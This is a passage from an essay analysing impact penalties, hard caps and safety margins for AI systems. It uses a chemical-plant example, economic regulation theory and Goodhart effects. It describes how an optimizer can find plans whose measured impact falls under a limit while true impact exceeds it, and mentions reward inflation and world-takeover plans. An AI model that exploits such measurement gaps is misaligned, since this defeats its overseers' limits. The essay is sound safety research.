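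Some gains in skill don't push the AI toward the threshold. These figures assume that skill makes each tonne of waste more valuable, but it might instead let the plant make the same products with less waste. If the AI needed half as much waste for each level of output, it would still release 40 tonnes under a charge of 8. If it needed a tenth as much, it would release about 11. A real system could improve in both ways, but the danger comes from skill that makes waste more valuable. The most worrying case is a system that finds profitable new uses for impact faster than it finds ways to avoid it.

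### If the task score has a ceiling

Much of this trouble depends on the task score being unbounded. If the score is bounded, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, the penalty also sets a hard limit on impact, because no plan can score high enough to offset the penalty for exceeding that limit. Turner proved a matching result for his 2018 version of AUP, in which the score can't exceed 1.

His result applies even to the first step of a longer plan. The penalty for an action can never be negative, so later actions can't cancel an earlier penalty. If the penalty for a single action is more than 1, nothing the AI does afterward can make the plan worth starting.

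Suppose the score in the plant can't exceed 720, its original maximum. Under a charge of 8, the penalty for releasing more than 90 tonnes is greater than 720, so the AI never releases that much, whatever the value of s. A stronger AI releases less. At s = 2 it would release 80 tonnes without the ceiling, but with the ceiling it reaches the full score at 35 tonnes, and further waste would only add to the penalty. It releases 16 tonnes at s = 4 and 6 tonnes at s = 10.

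This is a good answer to the table above, and it makes a constant charge much safer than it first appears. But it guarantees only that the AI stays below a ceiling on impact. Suppose an order earns the full 720 if the plant fills it and nothing otherwise, and filling it takes 89 tonnes. The charge is 712, so the AI still gains 8 by filling the order. A hard enough task can therefore lead the AI to operate just under the ceiling. Whether the ceiling is below the catastrophe threshold depends on the penalty weight.

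The guarantee can also fail if the AI replans as it goes. Turner described an agent that expects a button press to add 0.5 to its task score at a penalty of 0.1. If the press fails, the agent has the same reason to press again, because the penalty it has already incurred no longer affects its choice. If the presses keep failing, it will keep pressing, so its total impact has no limit. Turner therefore made past penalties carry over, subtracting them from the value of every plan except doing nothing. The plant would need the same rule if the AI made a new plan every morning, since the previous day's waste may still be in the river.

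### When a cap beats a charge

A cap on impact and a charge for it can lead an AI to choose different plans from the same options. Turner illustrated this with someone who can earn $20 by mowing a lawn for an hour or $45 by delivering newspapers for four hours. Someone who values time at $10 an hour should mow the lawn, because the three extra hours delivering newspapers would bring in only $25 more. Someone with four free hours and no other use for them should deliver the newspapers. A cap puts an AI in the second position, where it will accept a lot of extra impact for a small gain.

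Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) worked out when a regulator should prefer a price to a quota. If the regulator knows everything, both work equally well, because some price can achieve any result that a quota can, provided that returns diminish. They differ when the regulator is unsure what cutting pollution will cost. A quota fixes the amount of pollution and leaves the cost uncertain, while a price does the opposite.

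In the plant's terms, the designer is unsure of a, the benefit of the first tonne. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the best charge over the best cap becomes

advantage = σ² × (C − D) / (2C²)

Here σ² is the variance of the designer's uncertainty about the benefit of one more tonne. C is how fast that benefit falls as the release grows, and D is how fast the harm from one more tonne rises. The charge is better if C is larger than D, and the cap is better if D is larger.

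Everyday harm in the plant is always 8 per tonne, so D is zero and the charge should do better than the cap. Across the tasks where a is between 6 and 14, the best cap, 20 tonnes, produces an average net value of 20, while a charge of 8 produces 45. The formula predicts a slightly larger gap because it allows negative releases. Under the charge, the AI releases the most waste in the tasks where releasing it brings the most benefit, and the designer doesn't need to know which tasks those are.

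*Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, a study of climate policy, reports a similar result on a much larger scale. It estimates that the best carbon tax would bring the world gains of $337 billion, compared with $69 billion for the best permit system. The tax would do better because each additional unit of emissions causes roughly the same damage.

A catastrophe threshold reverses the comparison. At 100 tonnes, the harm from one more tonne jumps from 8 to the value of the whole river, so D is enormous. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. But if the government only named a price, it might get too few planes.

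Weitzman concluded that prices can be a "disastrous choice of instrument" far more often than quantities can. In the formula, the advantage of a charge falls without limit as D grows or as C shrinks toward zero, whereas a very large advantage for the charge requires both to be small, with C the larger. When C is small, returns diminish slowly, so a slight misjudgment of the task changes the release a lot. In the plant, underestimating a by 1 adds 10 tonnes to the release under a constant charge. If returns diminished a tenth as fast, the same error would add 100 tonnes, which would be enough to ruin the river by itself.

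Caps also do better than charges if releasing waste is most useful when it is most harmful. For example, if customers order most in a dry summer, when the river is low, an AI under a charge will release more waste when it does the most harm.

His formula is a local approximation that assumes fairly small uncertainty and smooth curves, so we can't use it to calculate the advantage of a cap at a cliff. It also counts everything the producer gains as a real gain. That makes sense for a firm whose customers pay for what they get, but an AI's designers may have given it a poor goal. If s rises because the plant's products have become more valuable, people may want it to release more. But s can also rise because the AI has found a way to inflate its score, and then the charge lets it do more damage for no benefit. Since designers use impact penalties partly to guard against poor goals, they have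 more reason than Weitzman's regulator to prefer a cap.

His exception for diminishing returns also matters. Suppose the plant has only two options: release 50 tonnes for a benefit of 200, or release 120 tonnes for a benefit of 720. With a charge just above 6 per tonne, neither is worth doing. With a charge just below 6, the AI chooses 120 tonnes and ruins the river. No charge makes it choose 50 tonnes, but a cap of 90 tonnes does. Lowering the penalty weight in small steps would run into the danger Armstrong and Levinstein described, because here even the smallest step would skip the safe plan.

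### Putting a cap on top of a charge

Designers can combine pollution charges with licenses, as Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. In the simplest version, as Kennedy and colleagues describe it, a firm that pollutes more than its licenses allow pays a high price for the excess, and a firm that pollutes less receives a lower price for each unused license. Polluting always costs money, because even a firm below its allowance gives up a payment with each extra tonne. The licenses protect against very high pollution, while the payment for unused licenses gives firms a reason to pollute less than their licenses allow.

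A mixed scheme with well-chosen prices can't do worse than a pure charge or a pure cap because both are special cases of it, as *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (2009) notes. The scheme becomes a pure charge when its lower and upper prices are equal, and a pure cap when the lower price is zero and the upper one is extremely high.

For an AI with a catastrophe to avoid, the natural version is a charge from the first unit of impact and a hard limit above it:

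P(x) = cx up to L, and infinite above L

This closely follows the harm in the plant. Kennedy and colleagues explain that a single polluter who pays for exactly the harm each tonne does will stop at the right point, whatever its own costs are. The regulator needs to know the harm but not the benefit. For the plant, that price is 8 per tonne up to 100 tonnes and then the value of the river. A charge of 8 per tonne with a limit at 90 differs from it only by the 10-tonne margin.

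With this combination, the AI releases nothing in the quarter of tasks where waste does more harm than good, and between 0 and 60 tonnes in the rest. The release stays below the limit in every task, and the average net value is 45, the highest any penalty could achieve. As the optimizer gets stronger, the release in the original plant rises from 40 tonnes at s = 1 to 80 at s = 2, then levels off at 90.

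The upper part has to be a true limit, not just a high price. In Roberts and Spence's scheme, a firm can always exceed its licenses if it pays enough. Economists value this "safety valve" in case cutting pollution turns out to be ruinously expensive. With a price of 40 per tonne above 90, the AI in the plant stays at 90 until s is about 13, but by s = 20 it pays the charge and goes up to 100. Murray, Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, suggested limiting how many extra permits a regulator sells through the safety valve, which restores a cap at a higher level.

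Firms can also trade the licenses in the Roberts and Spence scheme, so the regulator fixes the total and the firms that gain the most from polluting buy licenses from the others. Designers would need some version of this if several AI systems shared a river, because two plants that each keep to a limit of 90 tonnes could release 180 tonnes between them.

Adding the charge delays the pressure toward the limit but doesn't remove it. At 90 tonnes, one more tonne is worth 3s units to the AI, which exceeds the charge of 8 when s is above about 2.7. Above that value, the AI releases the full 90 tonnes, just as it would with the limit alone. With the charge, though, it would still turn on a cheap filter if it had one.

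## Setting the limit and its margin

Designers who choose a penalty or a cap must also set its value. They often start with a very strict setting and loosen it in steps until the AI becomes useful, a procedure that worried Armstrong and Levinstein. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, agree that any fixed step might skip the useful range, and they think other common ways of tuning a penalty weight have the same flaw.

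Smaller steps help only if a safe range exists. Armstrong and Levinstein thought the deeper problem was that there might be no such range. If people notice that the AI has done anything, they may report it and argue about it, and the news could affect AI research, economic policy or even philosophy. If the measure counts effects like these, even the smallest useful act has a large impact, and the AI must either do nothing or change a great deal.

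The range can also shrink in environments that magnify small disturbances, where an AI that merely moves around produces a world very different from the one that would exist if it had stood still. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI there stays idle until its penalty weight is very low. At that weight, the penalty hardly restrains it, and the measure can't distinguish a serious side effect from the changes that any action would cause.

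Armstrong and Levinstein get around this by exempting the intended result, which is easier to define than the harms. If designers want a message from the AI, they can leave the message's contents out of the measure and penalize everything else heavily. This moves the risk into the message, which Armstrong and Levinstein warn could still be very dangerous.

Designers can also loosen the limit in settings where mistakes do little harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing the AI in a series of increasingly realistic environments, with some deliberately extreme conditions. A simulated river can fail as often as necessary, but it fails at whatever level its programmers chose, so the simulation can't correct a wrong estimate of the real threshold.

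### A plan that no weight can select

Suppose an AI has only three plans.

| Plan | Impact | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 10 | 0.05 |
| Catastrophic plan | 100 | 1 |

With a penalty weight of μ, the modest plan is worth 0.05 − 10μ and the catastrophic plan is worth 1 − 100μ. The modest plan beats doing nothing only if μ is below 0.005. But the catastrophic plan beats doing nothing as soon as μ falls below 0.01, and it is already worth 0.5 when μ reaches 0.005. A designer who lowers the weight in tiny steps will therefore see the AI do nothing until the weight falls below 0.01, when it will switch to the catastrophic plan. No weight makes the AI choose the modest plan, but a hard limit of 50 does, as does any other limit from 10 up to just under 100.

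The plant with only two possible releases, in the discussion of caps and charges, had the same structure. We can see why this occurs by plotting each plan as a point, with impact on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, and stretching a string over the top of the points. A fixed weight can select only plans that touch the string. Here the string runs straight from doing nothing to the catastrophe, and its height at an impact of 10 is 0.1. The modest plan scores only 0.05 at that impact, so it lies below the string and no fixed weight can select it.

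Krakovna suspected a later version of AUP of behaving in this all-or-nothing way. She proposed a test in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. She wanted evidence that the agent would just put the strawberry on the plate, rather than switch between doing nothing and taking over the world as its designers changed the weight.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example of the same problem with a continuous range of plans. A system chooses an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees. As x grows, the task loss, cos(x), falls from 1 to 0, and the harm, sin(x), rises from 0 to 1. If harm is limited to 0.5, the best choice is 30 degrees. If harm is instead multiplied by a weight and added to the loss, the system chooses 90 degrees, where harm is greatest, for any weight below 1, and 0 degrees for any weight above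 1. A designer can't easily tell in advance whether a real task has this shape, because finding out means first solving the problem with a limit.

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it takes work. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, researchers needed seven complete training runs to find a weight that kept a neural network to no more than half of its parameters. A failed run there only wastes computing time, but every run also risks harm when designers are loosening the restraint on a dangerous AI.

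Ramirez and colleagues prefer methods that take the limit as given and adjust the penalty weight during training. The weight rises while the system is breaking the limit and falls while it is comfortably within it. On a classification task, this approach reached the required level across a wide range of settings, whereas none of the fixed weights they tried did. The weight usually starts at zero, so the system learns to respect the limit partly by breaking it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a working plant.

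They also argue that limits help with accountability. Inspectors can check whether a plant stays within 90 tonnes, and everybody can see when someone raises the figure to 95. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They don't extend this argument to preferences that people are willing to trade away, for which a penalty may suit better. They also concede that a system that meets a limit in training may break it on new data.

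### Turner's buffer

Turner worked out when slow loosening is safe even with a penalty. He writes the AI's objective as

score(plan) − impact(plan) / R

where R is an exchange rate, the inverse of the penalty weight. It is the amount of impact that costs one unit of score. When R is small, the AI does nothing. As the designer raises it, the AI switches to plans with higher scores and higher impact, until it behaves almost as if there were no penalty.

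Let R₁ be a rate by which the AI is sure to have reached a satisfactory plan, and let R₂ be a rate below which it is sure not to choose a catastrophic one. The AI's options are α-buffered, for some α above zero, if

R₂ ≥ (1 + α) × R₁

Once the AI has become useful, the designer can double the rate if α is 1, or triple it if α is 2, before any catastrophe can become attractive.

Nobody could list every plan that a capable AI might find, so Turner looked for a test that needs only a few facts. If task scores run from 0 to 1, the options are α-buffered whenever

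(impact of the smallest catastrophe) / (impact of the largest reasonable plan) ≥ (1 + α) / (best reasonable score − worst reasonable score)

A catastrophic plan can't score more than 1, so its penalty outweighs its score until R is at least as large as its impact. This gives R₂. R₁ comes from the reasonable plan with the best score. Once R reaches the largest reasonable impact divided by the gap between the best and worst reasonable scores, the penalty on this plan is no larger than that gap. Its score after the penalty is then at least the worst reasonable score, so it beats every plan that scores too low to be satisfactory. Dividing R₂ by R₁ gives the test.

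In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable scores differ by 0.3. The test allows (1 + α) / 0.3 to be at most 10, so α is 2. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, the AI is useful by the time R reaches 3.3, and it cannot choose a catastrophe before R reaches 10. If the designer also knows that the worst reasonable plan scores 0.4, a sharper version of the test raises the safe factor from 3 to 4.5.

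The three plans in the table fail the test, although the catastrophe there also has 10 times the impact of the modest plan. The modest plan scores 0.05, so the gap in scores can't exceed 0.05 even if the designer counts anything better than doing nothing as satisfactory. With a gap that small, the test requires a ratio of impacts above 20, and the catastrophe would need an impact of more than 200 for the designer to have any buffer. If the modest plan scored 0.5 instead, the original impacts would give an α of almost 4. A buffer therefore depends on how well the AI can do its job by safe means as well as on how much more impact the catastrophes have.

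A safe range may exist even when the test isn't met. In the chemical plant, suppose releases of 20 to 40 tonnes are satisfactory, and rescale the benefit so that its maximum of 720 counts as 1. The gap in scores is 0.25, so the test requires a ratio above 4, but the river fails at only 2.5 times 40 tonnes. A constant charge still works well here, because the AI releases 40 tonnes under a charge of 8 and doesn't reach 100 until the designer cuts the charge by three quarters, to 2. The test has to cover the worst collection of plans that fits the few facts it uses, and the plant's smooth curve is much more favorable than that.

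The test assumes a good impact measure, which Turner's inequality can turn into a safe setting but can't supply. Turner wants a measure that is easy to specify and assigns high impact to catastrophes and low impact to reasonable plans. He admits that people would still have to estimate the ratio of impacts informally, and thinks this is better than telling themselves that the penalty is probably severe enough. That seems right, but the ratio is hard to estimate reliably. Its numerator is the *smallest* measured impact of any catastrophic plan, so one catastrophic plan that the measure badly underrates is enough to eliminate the buffer, and optimization favors that plan if it scores high.

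The size of each step matters even with a proven buffer, because the buffer is a ratio. If α is 2 and the designer starts low enough, multiplying R by less than 3 each time can't carry the AI past the safe range, but adding a fixed amount can. For example, if the AI becomes useful at a rate of 0.03 and catastrophes become attractive at 0.1, a designer who goes from 0 to 1 skips the safe range between them.

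In an exercise Turner set for his readers, a team has proved that its AI is 1-buffered and plans to start at R = 1 and increase the rate modestly. Someone on the team is uneasy because the units of impact are arbitrary, so nobody has shown that R = 1 is safe. Turner would start at one paperclip's worth of impact, the unit from his 2018 design, and go up in steps of that size. The team also has to stop when the AI becomes useful. With an α of 2, tripling the rate once more to get a slightly better product may use up the whole buffer.

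### How search uses up a margin

All of this assumes that the designer can measure impact exactly. Suppose instead that the measured release of each plan in the chemical plant is the true release plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes. The limit is 90 tonnes and the river fails at 100, so the margin is two standard deviations. That looks adequate for a single plan, because a plan that would release 100 tonnes has only a 2.3 percent chance of measuring 90 or less.

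But suppose an optimizer finds 1,000 equally attractive plans with independent measurement errors. The largest underestimate among them averages about 16 tonnes. If every plan would actually release 106 tonnes, one will typically measure about 90 and pass. This doesn't require the AI to deceive anyone. It rejects the plans that measure too high, which leaves the ones whose releases were underestimated most. This is the regressional Goodhart effect, applied to a limit instead of a score.

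More search requires a larger margin. If the AI considers a million plans, the largest underestimate averages about 24 tonnes, so the designer has to lower the limit to about 76 tonnes to keep the true release near 100. Even then, the chance that a ruinous plan passes is roughly 50 percent, because the largest underestimate is often above its average. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a limit of about 72 tonnes.

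The lower limit doesn't make the plant cleaner, either. If releasing more waste always helps with the task, the AI will look for plans that measure 76 but actually release about 100. The people downstream then suffer 800 units of everyday harm, not the 608 calculated from the official figure.

Still, these numbers are fairly encouraging, because searching a thousand times as many plans requires only another 8 tonnes of margin. A more accurate measure would reduce the margin by more than that. If the standard deviation of the errors were 2.5 tonnes, the designer could raise the limit for a million plans to 88 tonnes.

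The size of the margin depends heavily on how independent the errors are. Similar plans usually have similar errors, so a million small variations on one plan give the AI far fewer than a million chances to find a large underestimate. If a faulty sensor makes every plan's estimate 5 tonnes too low, the AI gains nothing by searching, and the designer needs just 5 tonnes of extra margin. But shared errors can be much larger than random ones. If one outlet has no sensor, every plan that uses it will look clean, and the AI has to discover the outlet only once.

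Designers can catch many random errors by measuring the chosen plan again. A plan that measured at 90 tonnes but actually releases 106 will probably come out near 106 the second time, if the new error is independent of the first. This works only if the search doesn't use the second measurement. If the AI can keep submitting plans until one passes both checks, it will eventually find a plan whose release both underestimate.

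### When a few errors are enormous

A normal distribution has light tails, meaning that errors become rare very quickly as they grow. Huge errors are also uncommon under a heavy-tailed distribution, but not nearly so rare. The table compares normal errors with errors from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), both with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes. Each limit in the table would keep the true release at about 100.

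| Plans considered | Largest underestimate, normal errors | Limit needed | Largest underestimate, heavy-tailed errors | Limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 87 | 18 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 84 | 40 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 81 | 87 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 76 | 400 | none |

The designer might hardly notice the difference if the AI had only a hundred plans to choose from. But if it had a million, with heavy-tailed measurement errors, it could find one that is measured at 90 tonnes but releases 490, and then no limit above zero would protect the river.

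The same contrast between light and heavy tails appeared earlier in Gui and colleagues' results on best-of-N selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved a version of it for rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assuming that errors are independent of true value. Selection fails when the errors have much heavier tails than true value, because an extreme measured reward then almost always comes from an extreme error.

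Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually limit how far it drifts from the model they started with by penalizing the drift, which they measure by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues mainly study this kind of limit. They showed that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no drift. It behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produces an answer that the measure overrates enormously. These rare answers barely increase the penalty, much as a small chance of catastrophe can barely increase an AI's average impact and so stay within a limit on it.

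It is an open question whether real errors are like this. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and most of the scores looked roughly normal. They took this as evidence, but not proof, that the errors are also light-tailed, and they doubted that the errors are independent of true value. The result may not carry over to impact measures, because these have to predict physical and social damage rather than rate text, and many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed.

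El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish optimization that becomes useless for the true goal from optimization that harms it, and show that the tail of the measure's error distribution determines which occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, optimization still helps, even if the two are correlated. But they constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is poorly met. In that case, optimizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. The weight of the tail therefore does not determine by itself how bad the outcome will be.

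Gui and colleagues found that normally distributed errors can also make selection worse than picking at random if they are largest for the worst options. This seems likely to apply to impact, because large and unusual plans are harder to predict than small, familiar ones. Suppose the standard deviation of the error in the plant example is a fifth of the true release. With 1,000 plans to choose from, one that releases about 256 tonnes can appear to meet a limit of 90. With a million plans, one that releases about 3,300 tonnes can.

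Testing can't rule this out for more search than the test covers. Gui and colleagues prove that good results with a given number of candidates, however good, guarantee nothing about the results with a larger number. In one of their simulations, selection kept improving up to 512 candidates, although the errors had a slightly heavy tail and, in theory, the results must eventually decline. In the plant, a designer who checks 1,000 plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding an enormous error that affects one plan in 100,000. An AI that considers a million plans will come across about ten with that error. If designers can control how many plans the AI considers, they should keep that number within what they have tested.

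Designers could also choose less aggressively when the tail looks heavy. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does this for language models. It estimates the tail from the scores of the candidate answers to each prompt, then stays close to picking the top score when the tail is light and spreads its choices more evenly when the tail is heavy. Across tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, it did better than rules that always chose aggressively or always chose cautiously. Designers could widen a safety margin on the same principle, but they would need care, because the method estimates the tail of visible scores, whereas a limit fails because of errors that designers discover only by checking plans against actual outcomes.

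### A margin for the planet

Environmental scientists have had to set limits below thresholds they can't locate. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed "planetary boundaries" for nine processes that keep the Earth stable, such as the climate and the supply of fresh water. Where they could, they estimated the range in which dangerous change might begin and put the boundary at its safe end. For carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the range was 350 to 550 parts per million, so they set the boundary at 350.

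At the plant, this rule would set the limit at 80 tonnes if experts thought the river could fail anywhere between 80 and 120. The designer needs only the range, not the probability of each value within it. But this margin covers only uncertainty about the threshold. If the measure has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes and the AI considers a million plans, the designer has to subtract another 24 tonnes, lowering the limit to 56.

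The biogeochemist William Schlesinger criticized the planetary boundaries in the year they appeared. He feared that a threshold would encourage people to continue harmful habits until they were close to it, when it might be too late to change course, and that slow damage would continue below it. An optimizer operating just below its limit raises the same worry that he had about governments and industries.

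*Planetary Health Check* (2026), an annual assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. The 2009 proposal reported that three had been crossed, though part of the increase comes from boundaries that scientists couldn't quantify at the time.

These figures mainly show that a margin can't make anyone stop. They don't show that Schlesinger was right about what thresholds encourage. People had already crossed three boundaries when Rockström and colleagues drew them, and they didn't stop at the others. Nobody enforces the boundaries as such, and industries had their own reasons to pollute.

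A margin can still leave time to turn back after a limit has failed. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an interactive companion to the assessment, shows a zone of increasing risk between each boundary and a separate high-risk line. According to *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026), land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are still in the zone of increasing risk, while climate change, the condition of the living world, nutrient flows and synthetic pollutants are already past the high-risk line.

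*Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026) reports that only two of the nine processes, airborne particles and the ozone layer, have improved over the past decade. Governments protected the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a binding treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy it, rather than by setting a tolerable amount of damage and letting industry use all of it.

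## Using uncertainty about where catastrophe begins

Instead of setting a limit below a threshold they can't locate, designers could tell the AI how uncertain they are and let it weigh the danger itself. In the chemical plant, let C be the cost of ruining the river and F(x) the probability that the river fails at x tonnes or less. The AI then maximizes

B(x) − C × F(x)

where B(x) is still the task benefit. If C is large, an AI like this stays well below the most likely threshold. But it may do so by going to a lower level and stopping exactly there, task after task.

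### The risk in one more tonne

When the location of a threshold is uncertain, the estimated probability of catastrophe rises gradually instead of jumping at a single point. Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012) gives the example of an environmental variable that might rise from 0.49 to 0.51, just past the best guess for a threshold. Preventing the rise lowers the probability of a bad outcome by 100 percentage points if the guess is certain to be right, but by only 4 if the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range.

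The steepness of the slope is the probability density of the threshold, f(x), which is the chance per tonne that the threshold lies right at x. The AI keeps releasing waste until a little more would add as much expected cost as benefit:

B′(x) = C × f(x)

Suppose the AI believes that the river is equally likely to fail anywhere between 80 and 120 tonnes. The probability density is then zero below 80 and 1/40 between 80 and 120, so each tonne in that range adds 2.5 percentage points of risk. At 80 tonnes, one more tonne is worth 4 units to the AI. It stops there if the expected loss from that tonne, C/40, is more than 4, so if C is above 160. The AI therefore releases exactly 80 tonnes whether the river is worth 200 units or 2 million. In the range of tasks used earlier, where the benefit of the first tonne varies from 6 to 14, three quarters of the tasks end at exactly 80 when C is 1,000,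 just as they would with a hard limit of 80.

The pile-up disappears if the density rises gradually. Let it climb in a straight line from zero at 80 tonnes to a peak at 100 and fall back to zero at 120, which makes a triangle. The first tonne past 80 now carries almost no risk. With a cost of 1,000, the condition becomes

12 − 0.1x = 2.5 × (x − 80)

and the AI releases about 81.5 tonnes, accepting a 0.3 percent chance of ruining the river.

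The next table adds a normal distribution with the same average and spread as the triangular one. Each cell gives the release in tonnes and the chance of catastrophe.

| Belief about the threshold | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 80 to 120 | 95 (37.5%) | 80 (0%) | 80 (0%) |
| Triangular, 80 to 120 | 91.4 (16%) | 81.5 (0.3%) | 80.2 (0.003%) |
| Normal, average 100 | 91.5 (15%) | 81.6 (1.2%) | 75.0 (0.1%) |

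With a penalty of 1,000, the triangular and normal beliefs lead to almost the same release, but the risk is four times as high under the normal belief because it allows for thresholds below 80. With a penalty of 10,000, only the AI with the normal belief releases less than 80. The other two are certain that 80 is safe, so no penalty can make them release less. A designer who has the AI believe that the threshold is between 80 and 120 has therefore in effect set a limit of 80.

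The designer chooses both the penalty for catastrophe and the lower tail of the probability distribution over thresholds, with little evidence about either. The tail matters most when the penalty is high, and it covers thresholds so unlikely that few observations bear on them.

The cost assigned to catastrophe, C, also has to rise as the AI gets more productive. If the AI gets s times as much task score from each release, it behaves as if the cost were C/s. With the uniform belief and a cost of 1,000, it stays at 80 tonnes until s passes 6.25, but at s = 10 it releases 95 tonnes and accepts a 37.5 percent chance of catastrophe. A ceiling on the task score limits the risk however productive the AI becomes. If the score can't exceed 720 and doing nothing scores zero, the AI never accepts a risk above 720/C, which is 0.07 percent for a cost of a million.

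### When more uncertainty reduces caution

An AI that is less certain where the threshold lies is more careful, up to a point. Suppose the penalty for ruining the river is 200, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a band centered on 100.

| Possible thresholds | Release (tonnes) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | just under 100 | 0% |
| 90 to 110 | 90 | 0% |
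| 80 to 120 | 80 | 0% |
| 70 to 130 | 86.7 | 28% |
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 50% |

Widening the band lowers its bottom edge, which makes the AI cut back. But it also spreads the probability more thinly, so each tonne the AI cuts reduces the risk of catastrophe by less. If the band keeps widening, the reduction in risk eventually no longer justifies what the AI gives up by cutting back, and it returns to 100 tonnes.

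Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, proved a similar result for an ecosystem such as a lake, which can switch to a dirtier state when pollution crosses a threshold. A manager who knows that the lake is just below the threshold gains nothing by cutting pollution further. Under some uncertainty, a cut is worth making because it lowers the chance of crossing, but under a great deal of uncertainty the same cut barely changes that chance. In earlier economic models, uncertainty about the threshold always increased caution. Brozović and Schlenker explain the difference partly by the fact that those models treated a catastrophe as a one-time penalty, whereas their lake can switch in both directions.

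The plant does have a one-time penalty, yet caution still falls once the band is wide enough. In the plant, the change in caution depends on whether the extra uncertainty raises or lowers the probability density at the level where the AI would otherwise stop. In the published version of *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, Brozovic and Schlenker (2011) suggest that the reversal helps explain why regulators often give conflicting advice under uncertainty. The economist Florian Diekert likewise notes that an unknown threshold may lead people to keep to a safe minimum standard or to take less precaution, depending on how the cost of control compares with the reduction in risk.

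Climate economists have applied the density condition to real policy. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) models a policymaker who chooses emissions without knowing the temperature at which the climate will tip. Lemoine and Traeger call the extra risk from one more unit of emissions, multiplied by the loss from tipping, the "marginal hazard effect". This product plays the same role as C × f(x) in the plant.

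Without tipping points, the best carbon tax in the model is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2015, and warming peaks at 3.3°C. Adding a possible tipping point that doubles the climate's long-run response to carbon dioxide raises the tax to $13.50 and lowers the peak to 2.8°C. Making the threshold more uncertain by raising its highest possible value toward 9°C moves the best policy back toward the one that ignores tipping.

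In the model's base case, the tipping threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from the highest temperature already reached up to 4.27°C, with an average of 2.5°C. These figures imply that the best policy still has a nearly 60 percent chance of crossing it, compared with more than 70 percent if the policymaker ignores tipping. Because tipping in this model makes the climate worse but doesn't end civilization, the policymaker trades it against other goods, and an AI that receives a moderate penalty for catastrophe will do the same.

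Lemoine and Traeger also modeled a policymaker who is especially averse to risks whose probabilities are poorly known. In theory, this aversion can increase or decrease caution. In their simulations, even extreme aversion raised the 2015 tax by only 6 percent.

### What the AI can find out

In these examples, the AI itself is uncertain and its score includes a penalty for catastrophe. If only the designer is uncertain, the AI's behavior doesn't change. Under a hard limit of 90 tonnes, it releases 90 even if the designer thinks the river has a one-in-four chance of failing at that level. The designer can use this uncertainty to protect the river only by lowering the limit, as in the discussion of margins, or by including the uncertainty in the AI's score.

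An AI's uncertainty about the threshold may not last. A capable system might study the river and narrow the range from 80–120 to 95–105. With a catastrophe penalty of 1,000, it would then release 95 tonnes instead of 80. If it learned the exact threshold, it would release just under that amount, which averages 100 tonnes across thresholds from 80 to 120. The river would always survive, and the average task benefit would rise from 640 to 693, but everyday harm to people downstream would rise from 640 to 800.

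The AI can also learn from releases that don't cause a catastrophe. If the plant releases 95 tonnes and the river doesn't fail, the threshold must be above 95, so releasing 95 tomorrow is safe. Each additional tonne above 95 becomes more likely to be the one that crosses the threshold, because all the probability now lies between 95 and 120.

This gives the AI a reason to experiment early, because it runs the risk of a new level once but can use that level every day afterward. Suppose it expects 30 days of production, and ruining the river carries a one-time penalty C of 1,000 without stopping the plant. Under the uniform belief, it releases about 112 tonnes on the first day, with a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. If the river survives, the AI goes no higher, since fewer days remain and the untested range is narrow. A designer who sets C by comparing it with one day's production will make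 it far too low.

Lemoine and Traeger found that learning of this kind can create a pile-up of its own, because extra emissions carry a risk of tipping only if they push the temperature to a new high. In a version of their model where temperature responds to emissions immediately, the best policy for most of the next century is to hold the temperature at the highest level known to be safe. When they included the real delay between emissions and warming, the temperature no longer stayed at that level, because the policymaker couldn't control it precisely. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014), the published version, kept this kind of learning and found that possible tipping points raise the best emissions tax by more as time passes.

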